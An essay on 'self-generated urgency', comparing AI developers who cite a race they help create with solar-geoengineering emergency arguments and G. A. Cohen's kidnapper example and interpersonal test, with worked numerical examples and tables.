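# Self-generated urgency: when racing AI developers create the emergency they cite

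## What an urgency claim says and what it means to create the emergency

An urgency claim is an argument that a danger with a deadline justifies acting sooner, or with fewer checks, than people would otherwise accept. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that they have no time to slow down because a rival is close behind. Each of these companies is also one of the rivals the others cite. Someone who warns of climate change is in a different position, because warming will continue whatever that person does. Urgency is self-generated when whoever claims it helps to create or sustain the danger.

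How much a company adds to a danger does not determine whether its argument is good. A company could be the main reason a race exists and still be right about what it should do next, while a company that adds almost nothing to the danger could have a bad argument.

The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California's Senate Bill 53, available in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. State officials must review that definition every year, which is sensible because a fixed quantity of computing is unlikely to identify the leading models for long.

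In an AI race, developers or states speed up AI work because they expect others to get ahead. Much of the pressure comes from ordinary commercial competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments face a similar trade-off when they believe that other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

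It is less clear what developers are racing towards. Many people who talk of a race have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) pointed out that there may be no finish line, only a permanent effort to stay ahead, and that arriving first may bring little benefit, since latecomers can use the leader's research. People also disagree about who is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual race to AGI is mainly among American companies, despite the talk about China.

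*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between states: a rival may win, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI systems far smarter than they are. The first danger is a reason to race faster, while the other two are reasons not to race. People who make urgency claims usually cite the first danger and accept the other two in order to prevent it.

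For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. "Competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems because they are racing, tied for the highest severity score. On average, the panel estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody takes new precautions. With pragmatic precautions, the estimate fell below 10%. These figures are averaged beliefs, not measured frequencies, and they cover the danger of racing rather than the danger of losing the race.

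Some of the relevant capabilities already exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2026 essay that his company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks, which could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security.

### The race argument

Reduced to its premises, the standard argument for hurrying goes like this:

1. Someone will build powerful AI, whatever we do.
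2. Unless we hurry, a worse actor will build it first.
3. That outcome would be worse than the risks of hurrying.
4. So we must hurry.

"We" may be a company or a country, and "worse" may mean authoritarian, hostile or just careless. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the company's mission and how its model Claude should behave, gives a company version. It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others who care less about safety. Anthropic calls this a calculated bet. Strictly, this is an argument for taking part rather than for hurrying, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep up as it advances.

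Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the argument in *Against racing to AGI*, but first they reconstruct the version addressed to governments. That version needs four assumptions: (1) AGI is feasible soon; (2) whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else; (3) a nation's security therefore depends on who gains that advantage; and (4) another actor is already racing, or probably will.

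Premise 2 in the list above, like the last of these assumptions, is the one that the speaker's own conduct helps to make true. It is a forecast about a rival, whose speed depends partly on the speaker. A leading developer can make a rival more able to race, because the rival can copy its published methods, steal its model, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Successful releases also draw investment into the whole field. The leader can also make a rival more willing to race, since a rival who sees the leader racing has reason to think that holding back would be foolish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could in this way become a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

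Premise 1 has a milder version of the same problem, because only a few companies can build powerful AI. When one of them says that someone will build it, the company is partly describing its own plans.

A serious reply to all this is that if the rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger will come whatever the speaker does, so joining in adds little risk and may prevent the rival's victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that any real rival is certain to race, though they do not try to refute the reply for a rival who is. They argue that restraint makes an opponent substantially less likely to race. They support this with reasoning about incentives rather than observation, and they are more confident that racing changes what opponents believe about their incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves. The disagreement therefore depends on how strongly a particular rival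 responds to the particular speaker, which is an empirical question.

### "Go faster" and "not until everyone does"

People invoke the AI race to make two different claims. One is that developers must go faster because rivals are close. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made this kind of claim in August 2026 when he stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). OpenAI has used the same reasoning against particular rules, arguing that restrictions on the use of copyrighted material would damage America's prospects against China.

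The other claim is "we cannot slow down until everyone does". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the safeguards the company's models need, contains the fullest statement of this claim by a developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued without them, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It makes some further commitments that apply if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

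In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

The claim that a developer should go faster needs different support from the claim that it should not slow down alone. Someone making the first claim has to show that extra speed would change who arrives first, or by how much, and that this is worth the checks that would be lost. Someone making only the second doesn't have to show this, and can sincerely want a coordinated slowdown, in which several developers or states slow together. But they still assume that if they stopped, the danger would be about as large as before, or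 larger, so they need to give some evidence about their own effect on the danger.

Every competitor can also make this claim at the same time. Askell and colleagues describe responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which each party would prefer that all were careful but none wants to be careful alone. They say it helps to limit what a company could lose if it cooperates and the others do not. A developer that says it cannot slow down until everyone does is saying that this loss is too large. It and all its competitors may be right about that, in which case nobody slows down.

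### Measuring a claimant's contribution

A claimant's contribution to the danger is the difference between the current danger and what it would be if the claimant stopped. In an invented example, developers A, B and C are all working towards the same dangerous capability. At their current pace, A will reach it in 12 months, B in 14 and C in 24. The measure of danger is simply how soon the first developer gets there, and C's pace is assumed not to depend on anyone else's.

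If B's pace doesn't depend on A's, the first arrival moves from month 12 to month 14 when A stops. But B may be as fast as it is because it borrows A's methods and is funded by the investment that A's releases attract. If B would need 24 months without A, stopping A delays the first arrival to month 24.

| | B is independent of A | B depends on A |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival if A continues | month 12 | month 12 |
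| First arrival if A stops | month 14 | month 24 |
| A's contribution | 2 months | 12 months |

A's sentence "B is right behind us" is true in both columns, since B is two months behind in each. Urgency claims nearly always cite how close a rival is, but a rival may be close because it is following the claimant. Its closeness is therefore no evidence about how much of the danger would remain if the claimant withdrew.

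Because C arrives at month 24, A's withdrawal can delay the first arrival by at most 12 months, even if B could do nothing without A. The delays from separate withdrawals also don't add up to the delay from a joint one. In the column where B is independent, A stopping alone would delay the first arrival by two months, and B stopping alone would not delay it at all, since A would still arrive at month 12. If both stopped, the first arrival would move to month 24, a delay of 12 months. That difference is the case for a coordinated slowdown, and it explains how each competitor's excuse for not stopping can be accurate while the excuses taken together are misleading.

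The danger depends on who develops the capability as well as when. If A is careful and B is reckless, A's withdrawal delays the capability by two months but leaves B to develop it first, which could be more dangerous on balance. A's contribution to the danger would then be negative. Anthropic has this in mind when it warns that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. This is the strong version of the replaceability reply, the defence that someone else would do the same thing, or something worse, if the claimant did not. The reply is most convincing when B is independent of A. If B depends on A, B would develop the capability at month 24 rather than month 14, and the extra ten months might be enough to make it less dangerous.

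In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a dependent follower more formally, using a leading and a following country. Each month the follower advances through its own research and also closes about a tenth of the remaining gap by picking up knowledge from the leader. If the leader halts, this second gain shrinks toward zero as the follower gets closer. In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. It needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months.

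Gan derived the 81% by fitting the model to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan labels the figure as not directly measured. Gan also does not conclude that a leader can safely stop. The extra room is finite, and the follower will overtake a leader that moves more slowly than the follower's own research, unless the leader finishes first. The model does show that how long a leader can pause without being overtaken depends on where the follower's progress comes from, as well as on the lead in months.

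### Three questions for any urgency claim

The example suggests what to ask of anyone who pleads an emergency:

1. What produces the danger?
2. How much of it would remain if the claimant stopped?
3. Does the proposed remedy add to it?

The answers can differ because a developer can help create an emergency without being able to end it. In the example, developers, including A, create all of the danger, but if B is independent, nearly all of it remains when A stops.

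Whether the proposed remedy would help is a separate question, because a claimant can propose doing more of what caused the problem. Suppose A follows the race argument and reaches the dangerous capability at month 10 instead of month 12. If B is independent, A's lead grows from two months to four, and everyone else has two months less to prepare. If B depends on A and stays two months behind, B arrives at month 12, and the capability has come two months early without increasing A's lead.

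## Solar geoengineering and the climate emergency

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, most often by putting particles in the upper atmosphere. Its supporters usually argue that warming is becoming dangerous, that countries have failed to cut emissions, and that people may therefore need a fast remedy despite its serious risks. They rarely call it a good idea in itself. Their claim of urgency seems better grounded than the one in the AI race argument, because the danger is physical and would remain even if everyone changed course.

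### Why warming outlasts emissions

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases absorb part of that heat and send some of it back down. The surface then has to get warmer before the planet loses as much energy as it receives.

The extra carbon dioxide stays in the air long after emissions stop. In *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010) writes that a typical molecule remains for several hundred years, while 10–15% of the gas remains for ten thousand years and 7% for a hundred thousand. The oceans also respond slowly, so they keep warming after emissions stop, which tends to raise the air temperature, and keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which tends to lower it. In most climate models these two effects roughly cancel, so cutting emissions to zero stops further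 warming but leaves the temperature near its peak for centuries.

The best-known form of solar geoengineering, stratospheric aerosol injection, would reduce incoming sunlight instead. Aircraft or balloons would carry a gas such as sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather, where it would form tiny reflective particles. Rasch and colleagues (2008) explain that particles last much longer there than in the lower atmosphere, where clouds and rain soon remove them, so a small supply has a large effect. The particles would not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so carbon dioxide would keep accumulating and making the oceans more acidic while the particles masked its effect on temperature.

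### Crutzen's "escape route"

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on ozone, made the modern case for this idea. *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006) starts from a dilemma about air pollution. The World Health Organization estimated at the time that pollution particles caused more than 500,000 early deaths a year, but the particles also reflect sunlight. Crutzen cited an estimate that they were cancelling 25–65% of greenhouse warming. Cleaning the air would save lives but also bring on the warming that the pollution had been preventing.

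Crutzen thought that cutting greenhouse gases was "by far the preferred way" out of the dilemma. But stabilising carbon dioxide would have required a 60–80% cut in emissions, and they had risen by 2% from 2001 to 2002. He therefore suggested studying whether a much smaller amount of sulphur, placed in the stratosphere, could produce the same cooling. Particles stay there for one to two years, compared with about a week in the lower atmosphere.

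Crutzen based his numbers on the volcano Mount Pinatubo, which threw about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere in June 1991 and cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C over the following year. Six months after the eruption, 6 million tonnes remained, with a calculated cooling effect of 4.5 watts per square metre, or 0.75 watts per million tonnes. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, so offsetting it would mean keeping about 5.3 million tonnes aloft (4 ÷ 0.75). Offsetting only the warming that cleaner air would expose, which Crutzen put at 1.4 watts, would take 1.9 million tonnes and cost $25–50 billion a year. Scaling linearly from one eruption is crude. Crutzen was asking for computer models and then small tests, not deployment.

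Speed was the main attraction. Crutzen expected the cooling to begin within about half a year, whereas cutting emissions takes decades. He called the method an "escape route" that governments might use if warming passed 2°C, or if it went faster than 0.2°C per decade. He also insisted that nobody should use the possibility to justify inadequate climate policies. Emissions cuts large enough to make the scheme unnecessary would be best, he wrote, but they looked like "a pious wish". He told Nature News that "desperation" had driven him to the idea, according to Stafford (2006), in *Should we flood the air with sulfur?*

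The reasoning was older than Crutzen's essay. In SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026), a collection of reflections on the essay, the political scientist Ina Möller points out that an advisory committee to the US president was already discussing reflective particles in 1965. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that major emissions cuts were politically and economically unfeasible, but it considered stratospheric sulphur too uncertain and preferred adaptation. Crutzen's reputation gave the proposal respectability it had lacked.

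Each later failure to cut emissions has strengthened the case for solar geoengineering. Preston (2011), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, writes that geoengineering was well outside the mainstream until the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen ended without a binding agreement. According to SRM360, carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2025, more than 25% above their level when Crutzen wrote. The main evidence that the world needs an emergency remedy thus comes from emitters' own choices.

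### The "Arm the Future" argument

Gardiner reconstructed the case that Crutzen and others were making as an argument in nine steps, which he called the "Arm the Future" argument. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. Reducing global emissions is by far the best way to address climate change.
2. There has been little progress on this in the last fifteen years or so.
3. There is little reason to think that this will change soon.
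4. Without very substantial progress soon, we may one day (probably fifty years or more from now) have to choose between catastrophic climate impacts and geoengineering.
5. Both options are bad.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
7. So if we have to choose, we should choose geoengineering.
8. If we don't start serious research soon, we won't be able to choose it.
9. So we need to start that research now.

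This argument is more modest than it may look, because it starts from the premise that geoengineering is bad and supports only research into it. It also seems hard to reject, since few people would prefer a catastrophe to a less harmful alternative.

Gardiner is suspicious of the case for solar geoengineering partly because it appeals to an emergency. People who claim exceptional circumstances are usually seeking an exemption from ordinary moral rules, and everyone sometimes wants one. He thinks the temptation is unusually strong with climate change because rich countries have caused most of the problem, while poorer countries and future generations will suffer much of the harm. People who benefit from emissions therefore have a reason to welcome weak arguments for continuing to emit, a tendency Gardiner calls moral corruption.

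Gardiner's more specific objections begin with timing. The Arm the Future argument concerns an emergency that its own supporters place decades away, so there is time to ask how it would come about. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond has no such time, and should pull the child out without stopping to ask who left the gate open. When the emergency is decades away, the best preparation may be to prevent it, as one might build a low wall around the pond. Gardiner suggests a crash programme to produce very cheap clean energy. In case the catastrophe came anyway, people could also prepare by stockpiling solar panels or setting up an international programme for climate refugees. The argument contains no reason to think that geoengineering research is better than these.

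The objection most relevant to self-generated urgency is about the word "we". The people who fail to cut emissions in steps 2 and 3 are alive now, while those who face the terrible choice in steps 4 and 7 will probably belong to a later generation. Using one word for both groups makes the choice sound like bad luck for humanity as a whole. Gardiner argues that there is an important moral difference between preparing for an emergency and preparing for one that will come about through "one's own moral failure".

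He concludes from this that someone whose moral failure puts other people in a very bad situation must do more than offer them a bad way out. The person must help them find better alternatives and compensate them if those alternatives are costly or harmful. So even if the Arm the Future argument were otherwise sound, the present generation would owe its successors much more than research. It might owe them a large compensation fund, and might even have to try risky geoengineering on itself so that later generations don't have to. It would owe even more if people let the crisis develop partly because they knew that someone else would eventually have to deal with it.

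Gardiner also doubts the argument's assumption that studying geoengineering has no effect on whether the emergency arrives. If politicians believe a cheap technical fix is available, they may try less hard to cut emissions, and the research will have helped to cause the emergency that justified it. He calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a phrase Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later applied to racing to AGI. Large projects also create institutions and careers that depend on the projects continuing, which makes it harder to keep research separate from deployment.

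Gardiner uses a parallel to show that something is wrong with the form of the argument. Climate chaos might one day force families to fight for survival. Fighting would be less bad than starving, and families who haven't prepared won't be able to do it. By the same reasoning, parents should now take their children out of school and train them for combat in the wilderness. Most people would call this an evasion of responsibility while there is still time to prevent the chaos. The parallel is a little unfair, since leaving school would harm a child far more than a research programme would burden a society. But it does show that the possibility of needing something later is not enough to decide what to do now.

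### Freiman's reply

In *Picking Our Poison*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman (2022) argues that if people really do have to choose between an environmental catastrophe and a less harmful programme of geoengineering, they ought to geoengineer. This claim is narrower than the one Gardiner attacks. Freiman is responding to Gardiner's suggestion that geoengineering might be wrong even then. Gardiner had compared some such choices to the mother's choice in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which the Nazis force her to give up one child or lose both. Someone in her position may choose correctly and still have her life ruined by the choice.

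Freiman replies that the people who research or carry out geoengineering need not be guilty of anything. They may have spent years trying to persuade others to cut emissions and want a backup plan because they expect to fail. He quotes Preston's point that, if failing to cut emissions is what stains us morally, we are already stained, and geoengineering could be a serious attempt to make amends. Freiman also rejects the view that decent people should refuse even to consider geoengineering. He argues that they can't judge whether refusing is right without knowing the risks of going without it.

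Freiman and Gardiner are closer on compensation than they seem. Freiman cites the philosopher Eric Mack's example of someone who breaks into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death. Mack holds that this is permissible but that the person must compensate the owner. Freiman notes that such a view might permit geoengineering as the only way to avoid a catastrophe while requiring those who benefit to compensate those it harms.

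Freiman is right about a government that must choose whether to use geoengineering in an emergency. Suppose the government has done more than any other to cause a catastrophe, and geoengineering would prevent more harm than it caused. If the government refused to use it because of its own guilt, other people would suffer. But no government faces that choice yet. Today people use the argument to decide what to fund while better options remain open, and Gardiner's objections are strongest against that use. In that case, the claimant's responsibility for the emergency increases its obligations. It also casts doubt on step 3, because a government that predicts its own continued failure could decide not to fail.

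### Who pleads a climate emergency now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and private companies made most of the public appeals. In October 2026, an initiative called Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies held a three-day summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate, which more than 250 people attended. The initiative's director, Joshua Elliott, told Heatmap News that existing climate policy could no longer lead to a safe future and that Donald Trump's second election had been "a nail in the coffin". Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) links the field's new confidence to the United Nations' acknowledgement that limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach.

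Other scientists have made similar arguments in more measured terms. In the SRM360 collection, Govindasamy Bala, who ran some of the first computer simulations of solar geoengineering, praised Crutzen for recognising a potential "planetary emergency" early. *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports that a leading scientist told the panel in September 2026 that governments should treat the technology as a serious option.

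The most prominent company, the Israeli-American start-up Stardust Solutions, is developing its own reflective particles. It has raised $75 million, including a $60 million round announced in October 2025, and hopes to sell to governments. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports the company's argument that humanity may need an "emergency brake" if emissions cuts fail. Stardust describes its work as research and development, not deployment. Amyad Spector, one of its founders, co-wrote *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026), which appeared in December. The paper opens by observing that global emissions are still far from where they need to be, and proposes using engineered particles to develop the measurements that any decision would require.

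Governments have been more guarded. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) cites two former government insiders who say that policymakers in the United States and the European Union are considering the technology but won't yet say so publicly. Britain's research agency ARIA has justified its £56.8 million programme more as a way to find out whether cooling could "ever be feasible, scalable, safe, and governable" than as a response to an emergency.

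People draw different conclusions from the facts that supporters cite. In November 2026 the UN climate conference in Antalya closed without agreeing on its main decision, after several governments objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports this failure alongside legal researchers' finding that the precautionary principle in international law weighs against any use of solar geoengineering.

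Who makes the argument matters. A researcher such as Elliott contributes almost nothing to global emissions, so when he says that countries will not cut them in time, he is forecasting what others will do. Stardust's emissions are also trivial. The company stands to profit if climate policy fails, which is a reason to check its claims carefully, but that does not make it a cause of the emergency. If the US government made Elliott's argument, it would be citing its own policy as the emergency.

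A government would probably have to make the emergency argument for solar geoengineering before anyone cooled the planet. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. The most likely deployers are therefore large states or groups of states. Because large states are generally large emitters, they, like racing AI developers, would be citing an emergency they had partly created.

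### What remains when the claimant stops

An invented example shows how much of the contrast remains. Suppose the world has warmed by 1.5°C and is warming by another 0.2°C per decade. Suppose also that further warming is proportional to further emissions, which is roughly true of carbon dioxide, and that one country is responsible for a fifth of those emissions. The table compares this with the earlier example of developers A, B and C, who would reach a dangerous capability in months 12, 14 and 24.

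| Who stops | Warming after 25 years | First arrival at the AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0°C | month 12 |
| One country, or developer A | 1.9°C | month 14, or month 24 if B depends on A |
| Everyone | 1.5°C | never, while they remain stopped |

The two cases look alike in the second row. A single country that stops emitting prevents only 0.1°C of warming, and developer A may delay the capability by only two months if it stops. Both can truthfully say that most of the danger would remain. A large emitter who says nobody else will cut emissions is making the same kind of excuse as a developer who says nobody else will slow down.

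The two cases differ in the bottom row. If every emitter stopped, three-quarters of the warming in the example would remain, because carbon dioxide already in the air would go on trapping heat. If every developer stopped, the danger of someone reaching the new capability first would end for as long as they all kept to it, because that danger consists of what competitors are going to do. The difference is not absolute, since published methods, computer chips and downloadable models would remain and make it easier to start again. But they would not produce the next capability unless somebody decided to use them.

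This also means that a country can be responsible for past harm without adding to the danger now. If it had emitted heavily for a century and then reached zero, it would have no emissions left to cut. Its current conduct would no longer contribute to the warming it cites, though it might owe a great deal of compensation for its earlier emissions. An AI developer that cites a rival's progress as a reason to keep going, by contrast, is still competing.

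The remedies also differ, because racing faster intensifies an AI race, whereas reflecting sunlight counteracts warming. Lazard's collection *Planetary Power* (2026) describes clear evidence from volcanoes and climate models that reflecting sunlight could begin to lower average temperatures within months. The same evidence suggests that the cooling would be uneven and would change rainfall in ways that models cannot closely predict. Even so, the reflective particles would not add to the greenhouse gases that cause warming.

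They might do so indirectly, if the prospect of cooling weakened efforts to cut emissions, as Gardiner fears. But Freiman notes that countries at relatively low risk from warming might instead cut emissions to stop a more vulnerable country from geoengineering alone, though he thinks it unclear what to expect. Until there is better evidence about how governments respond, the effect Gardiner fears is a serious risk rather than an established harm. States could also compete over geoengineering itself. Lazard's collection warns that governments and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing it for strategic advantage.

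### Termination shock

Solar geoengineering could also create a new emergency. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them until enough of the greenhouse gases were gone. If the supply suddenly stopped after decades of use, the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly, an effect called termination shock. The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaigning organisation, cited this risk when it criticised Stardust's plans.

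Suppose governments use particles to hold warming at 1.5°C for 50 years while emissions continue as before. At 0.2°C per decade, the particles will be offsetting 1°C of warming by the end. If a war or financial crisis then stops the programme, the particles will soon disappear, though the oceans will delay some of the warming. If 0.8°C of the offset warming returns in the first ten years, the planet will warm four times as fast as it did before the programme began. People, crops and ecosystems would have far less time to adapt to the same rise in temperature.

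Gardiner considers larger programmes, which would mask between 2°C and 6°C of warming. He argues that stopping such a programme would probably be worse than never having started it, because temperatures would rebound so quickly. He also reports that many scientists think it would soon commit the world to continuing indefinitely.

If the injections stopped after decades of rising emissions, the particles would disappear but the earlier climate would not come back, because the air would contain much more carbon dioxide. Crutzen wrote that people could stop at short notice if they discovered bad side effects, and that the atmosphere would return to its earlier state within a few years. This is reasonable for a brief trial or a small programme. In the example, though, the warming after a sudden stop would go well beyond 0.2°C per decade, the rate at which Crutzen thought deployment might be justified,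 so stopping would create his conditions for starting again.

Crutzen's dilemma about air pollution was already a mild version of this problem. Sulphur from industry had unintentionally offset part of the warming for decades, and cleaner air was bringing that warming back. Countries could not sensibly keep polluting forever to avoid this, but they could have cut greenhouse gases as they cleaned the air. Cutting emissions during solar geoengineering would likewise limit termination shock. Freiman cites a 2015 proposal by David Keith and Douglas MacMartin for geoengineering that would be temporary and moderate from the start. If a programme offsets less warming, less warming returns when it stops. If several states could each maintain the supply of particles, the cooling could continue after one withdrew.

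A state that had already used reflective particles to mask a degree of warming would have a very strong claim to urgency. It could rightly say that it must not stop, even though its own programme had created the danger of a sudden rebound, because continuing would now reduce that danger and stopping would make things worse. The time to object would have been before it started, or during the decades when it could have cut emissions and reduced its dependence on the particles.

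## Cohen's kidnapper: a speaker who makes his own premise true

Gardiner objected to people who prepare for an emergency that will come from their own moral failure. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen had already examined a simpler case in lectures at Stanford, *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991). A kidnapper is holding a child, and someone offers the parents this argument:

1. Children should be with their parents.
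2. This kidnapper will not return this child unless the parents pay him.
3. So the parents should pay.

There are reasons not to pay, such as the risk of encouraging other kidnappers. But so much is at stake that paying is often right, and a family friend could give the parents this argument with a clear conscience.

Now suppose the kidnapper makes the argument himself. He tells the parents that children belong with their parents, that he won't return theirs unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay him. The principle and the facts are the same, and the conclusion follows just as well. But the argument now discredits the speaker, because he himself makes the second premise true.

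Cohen grants that the main wrong is the kidnapping, not what the kidnapper says. The kidnapper may even do the parents a service by telling them how to get their child back. Anyone who gives the argument can be asked for evidence that the kidnapper will keep the child, but only the kidnapper has to justify keeping the child. Cohen makes the same demand of anyone who "makes, or helps to make" a premise true. The words "helps to make" matter for the AI race because no developer creates it alone.

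### The interpersonal test

Arguments for policies usually contain predictions about how people will behave. "We should do A because they will do B" may be a good reason for doing A. But Cohen says that A has a comprehensive justification only if they are also justified in doing B. His interpersonal test is a way of finding out. It works like this:

1. Find the premise that predicts what some group of people will do.
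2. Imagine a member of that group giving the argument, in the first person, to someone the policy affects.
3. Ask the speaker to justify the predicted behaviour.
4. If the speaker has no good answer, the argument does not justify the policy comprehensively, whoever first put it forward.

Cohen designed the test for an argument about tax. In March 1988 Nigel Lawson, the British finance minister, cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut said that inequality is justified when it benefits the worst-off. They predicted that talented people would work harder at the lower rate and that the poor would gain through jobs or tax revenue. Cohen did not dispute the prediction, and he accepted a version of the principle, which he took from the philosopher John Rawls. He asked what happens when the talented rich make this argument to the poor.

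The rich would have to tell the poor, "If our tax goes up, we will work less, and you will be worse off." A poor person could reply that the rich would still be much better off than the poor if they worked just as hard at a 60% tax rate, and ask why they would work less. The rich can't answer that the inequality is necessary to help the poor, because they themselves make it necessary.

Another possible answer is that the rich are unable to work as hard at the higher tax rate, but Cohen thought most were merely unwilling and would take longer holidays or go home at five instead of six. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that some people can only do their best under particular incentives, as a runner may need competition to run a fast time. Cohen conceded that he had not ruled this out. He also accepted that some jobs are so gruelling that high pay only compensates for them. Some people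 might instead claim to deserve their pay. Cohen rejected that claim but did not say it would fail the test, since he was criticising the argument that relied only on high pay helping the poor.

Both arguments leave out the best option for the person who hears them. The race argument from the first section has the same gap:

| | Kidnapper | Tax cut | AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option left out | He returns the child without payment | The rich work just as hard at 60% | Developers slow down together |
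| Option recommended | The parents pay | The rich work hard at 40% | The speaker hurries and arrives first |
| Outcome to avoid | He keeps the child | The rich work less at 60% | A worse rival arrives first |
| Who could bring about the option left out | The kidnapper alone | The rich, mostly as a group | The speaker and its rivals together |

The last row shows the main weakness in the comparison. The kidnapper can release the child whenever he chooses, but a developer cannot slow its rivals just by deciding to.

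### The race argument in the first person

The race argument already contains the word "we", but its premises hide much of what the speaker does. Suppose developer A, from the earlier example, gives it to the public with its own part included, and suppose that B's speed depends partly on A:

1. We and a few companies like us are going to build powerful AI.
2. B, which is less careful than we are, will get there first unless we hurry. B is moving so fast partly because it copies our methods and fears our lead.
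3. You would be worse off if B got there first than if we took the risks of hurrying.
4. So you should accept fewer checks on us.

The public can now ask A why it is helping to make the race so fast. An economist making the same argument would only need evidence of how fast B was moving, but A must also defend its own conduct.

If B is independent of A, the test works less directly. B would arrive in month 14 whatever A did, so A does not help make its own second premise true. But A does help make B's premise true, because B can cite A when it tells its own public why it must hurry. Cohen gives an example with this structure from the months before Lithuania's independence. Moscow's generals could say that bloodshed must be avoided, that they would use force if the Lithuanians persisted, and that the Lithuanians should therefore give up. The Lithuanians could answer that they would persist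 even if the generals used force, so the generals should give up. If each side felt it owed the other a justification, it would have to show that the other's premise ought to be false, whether or not it was true.

If developer A's only justification for racing is that developer B is racing, and B's is that A is, neither has a comprehensive justification, even if each has described the other accurately. For a stronger justification, a developer needs a reason that does not depend on its rival's equally doubtful conduct, or a sincere willingness to stop if the rival does.

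The kidnapper can't give the second of these answers, since he can release the child without anyone else acting first. That answer also fits what Cohen expected of the rich. He described a society in which talented people in general accept modest pay, and did not require each of them to be "a unique moral hero". By that standard, a developer that won't stop alone does not automatically fail the test. It would fail if it also refused to stop with the others, or if it went faster than it needed to while waiting for them.

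The coherence of the first-person version also depends on the principle behind it. Cohen notes that a kidnapper who says children should be with their parents violates his own principle. If he says only that parents should pay to recover kidnapped children, that conflict disappears, though he still has to justify keeping the child. Similarly, a developer that hurries because it wants AI to be safe should be troubled by anything it does that speeds up a careless rival. A developer whose principle is only that its own country must win has less reason to be troubled, unless its work is helping the other country.

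Cohen also noticed that people avoid the awkward question by talking about themselves in the third person. British academics who wanted higher pay would warn that "academics will go abroad" when they meant that they themselves would go. Anthropic's phrase "coming regardless" is somewhat similar, although the company is open about its own part in AI development. The forecast would be easier to judge if the company said how much of what is coming it expects to build itself.

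### Is this just an attack on the speaker?

An obvious reply is that it should not matter who is speaking. If B is two months behind A, that is true no matter who says it. Logic textbooks usually treat answering an argument by attacking the person who makes it as a fallacy, the *argumentum ad hominem*. One variety is the *tu quoque* ("you too"), in which someone answers a criticism by pointing out that the critic does the same thing.

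It would be a mistake to conclude that a developer's forecast is false because the developer helped to make it true. If anything, the developer's part in the race is evidence that the forecast is right. But Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, argues that people who point out a gap between someone's words and deeds are rarely making that mistake. In a nineteenth-century example he discusses, critics call a sportsman cruel for killing hares and trout for amusement, and the sportsman asks why they eat meat. He is fairly challenging them to explain how killing for sport differs from killing for food, though he does not prove that hunting is acceptable.

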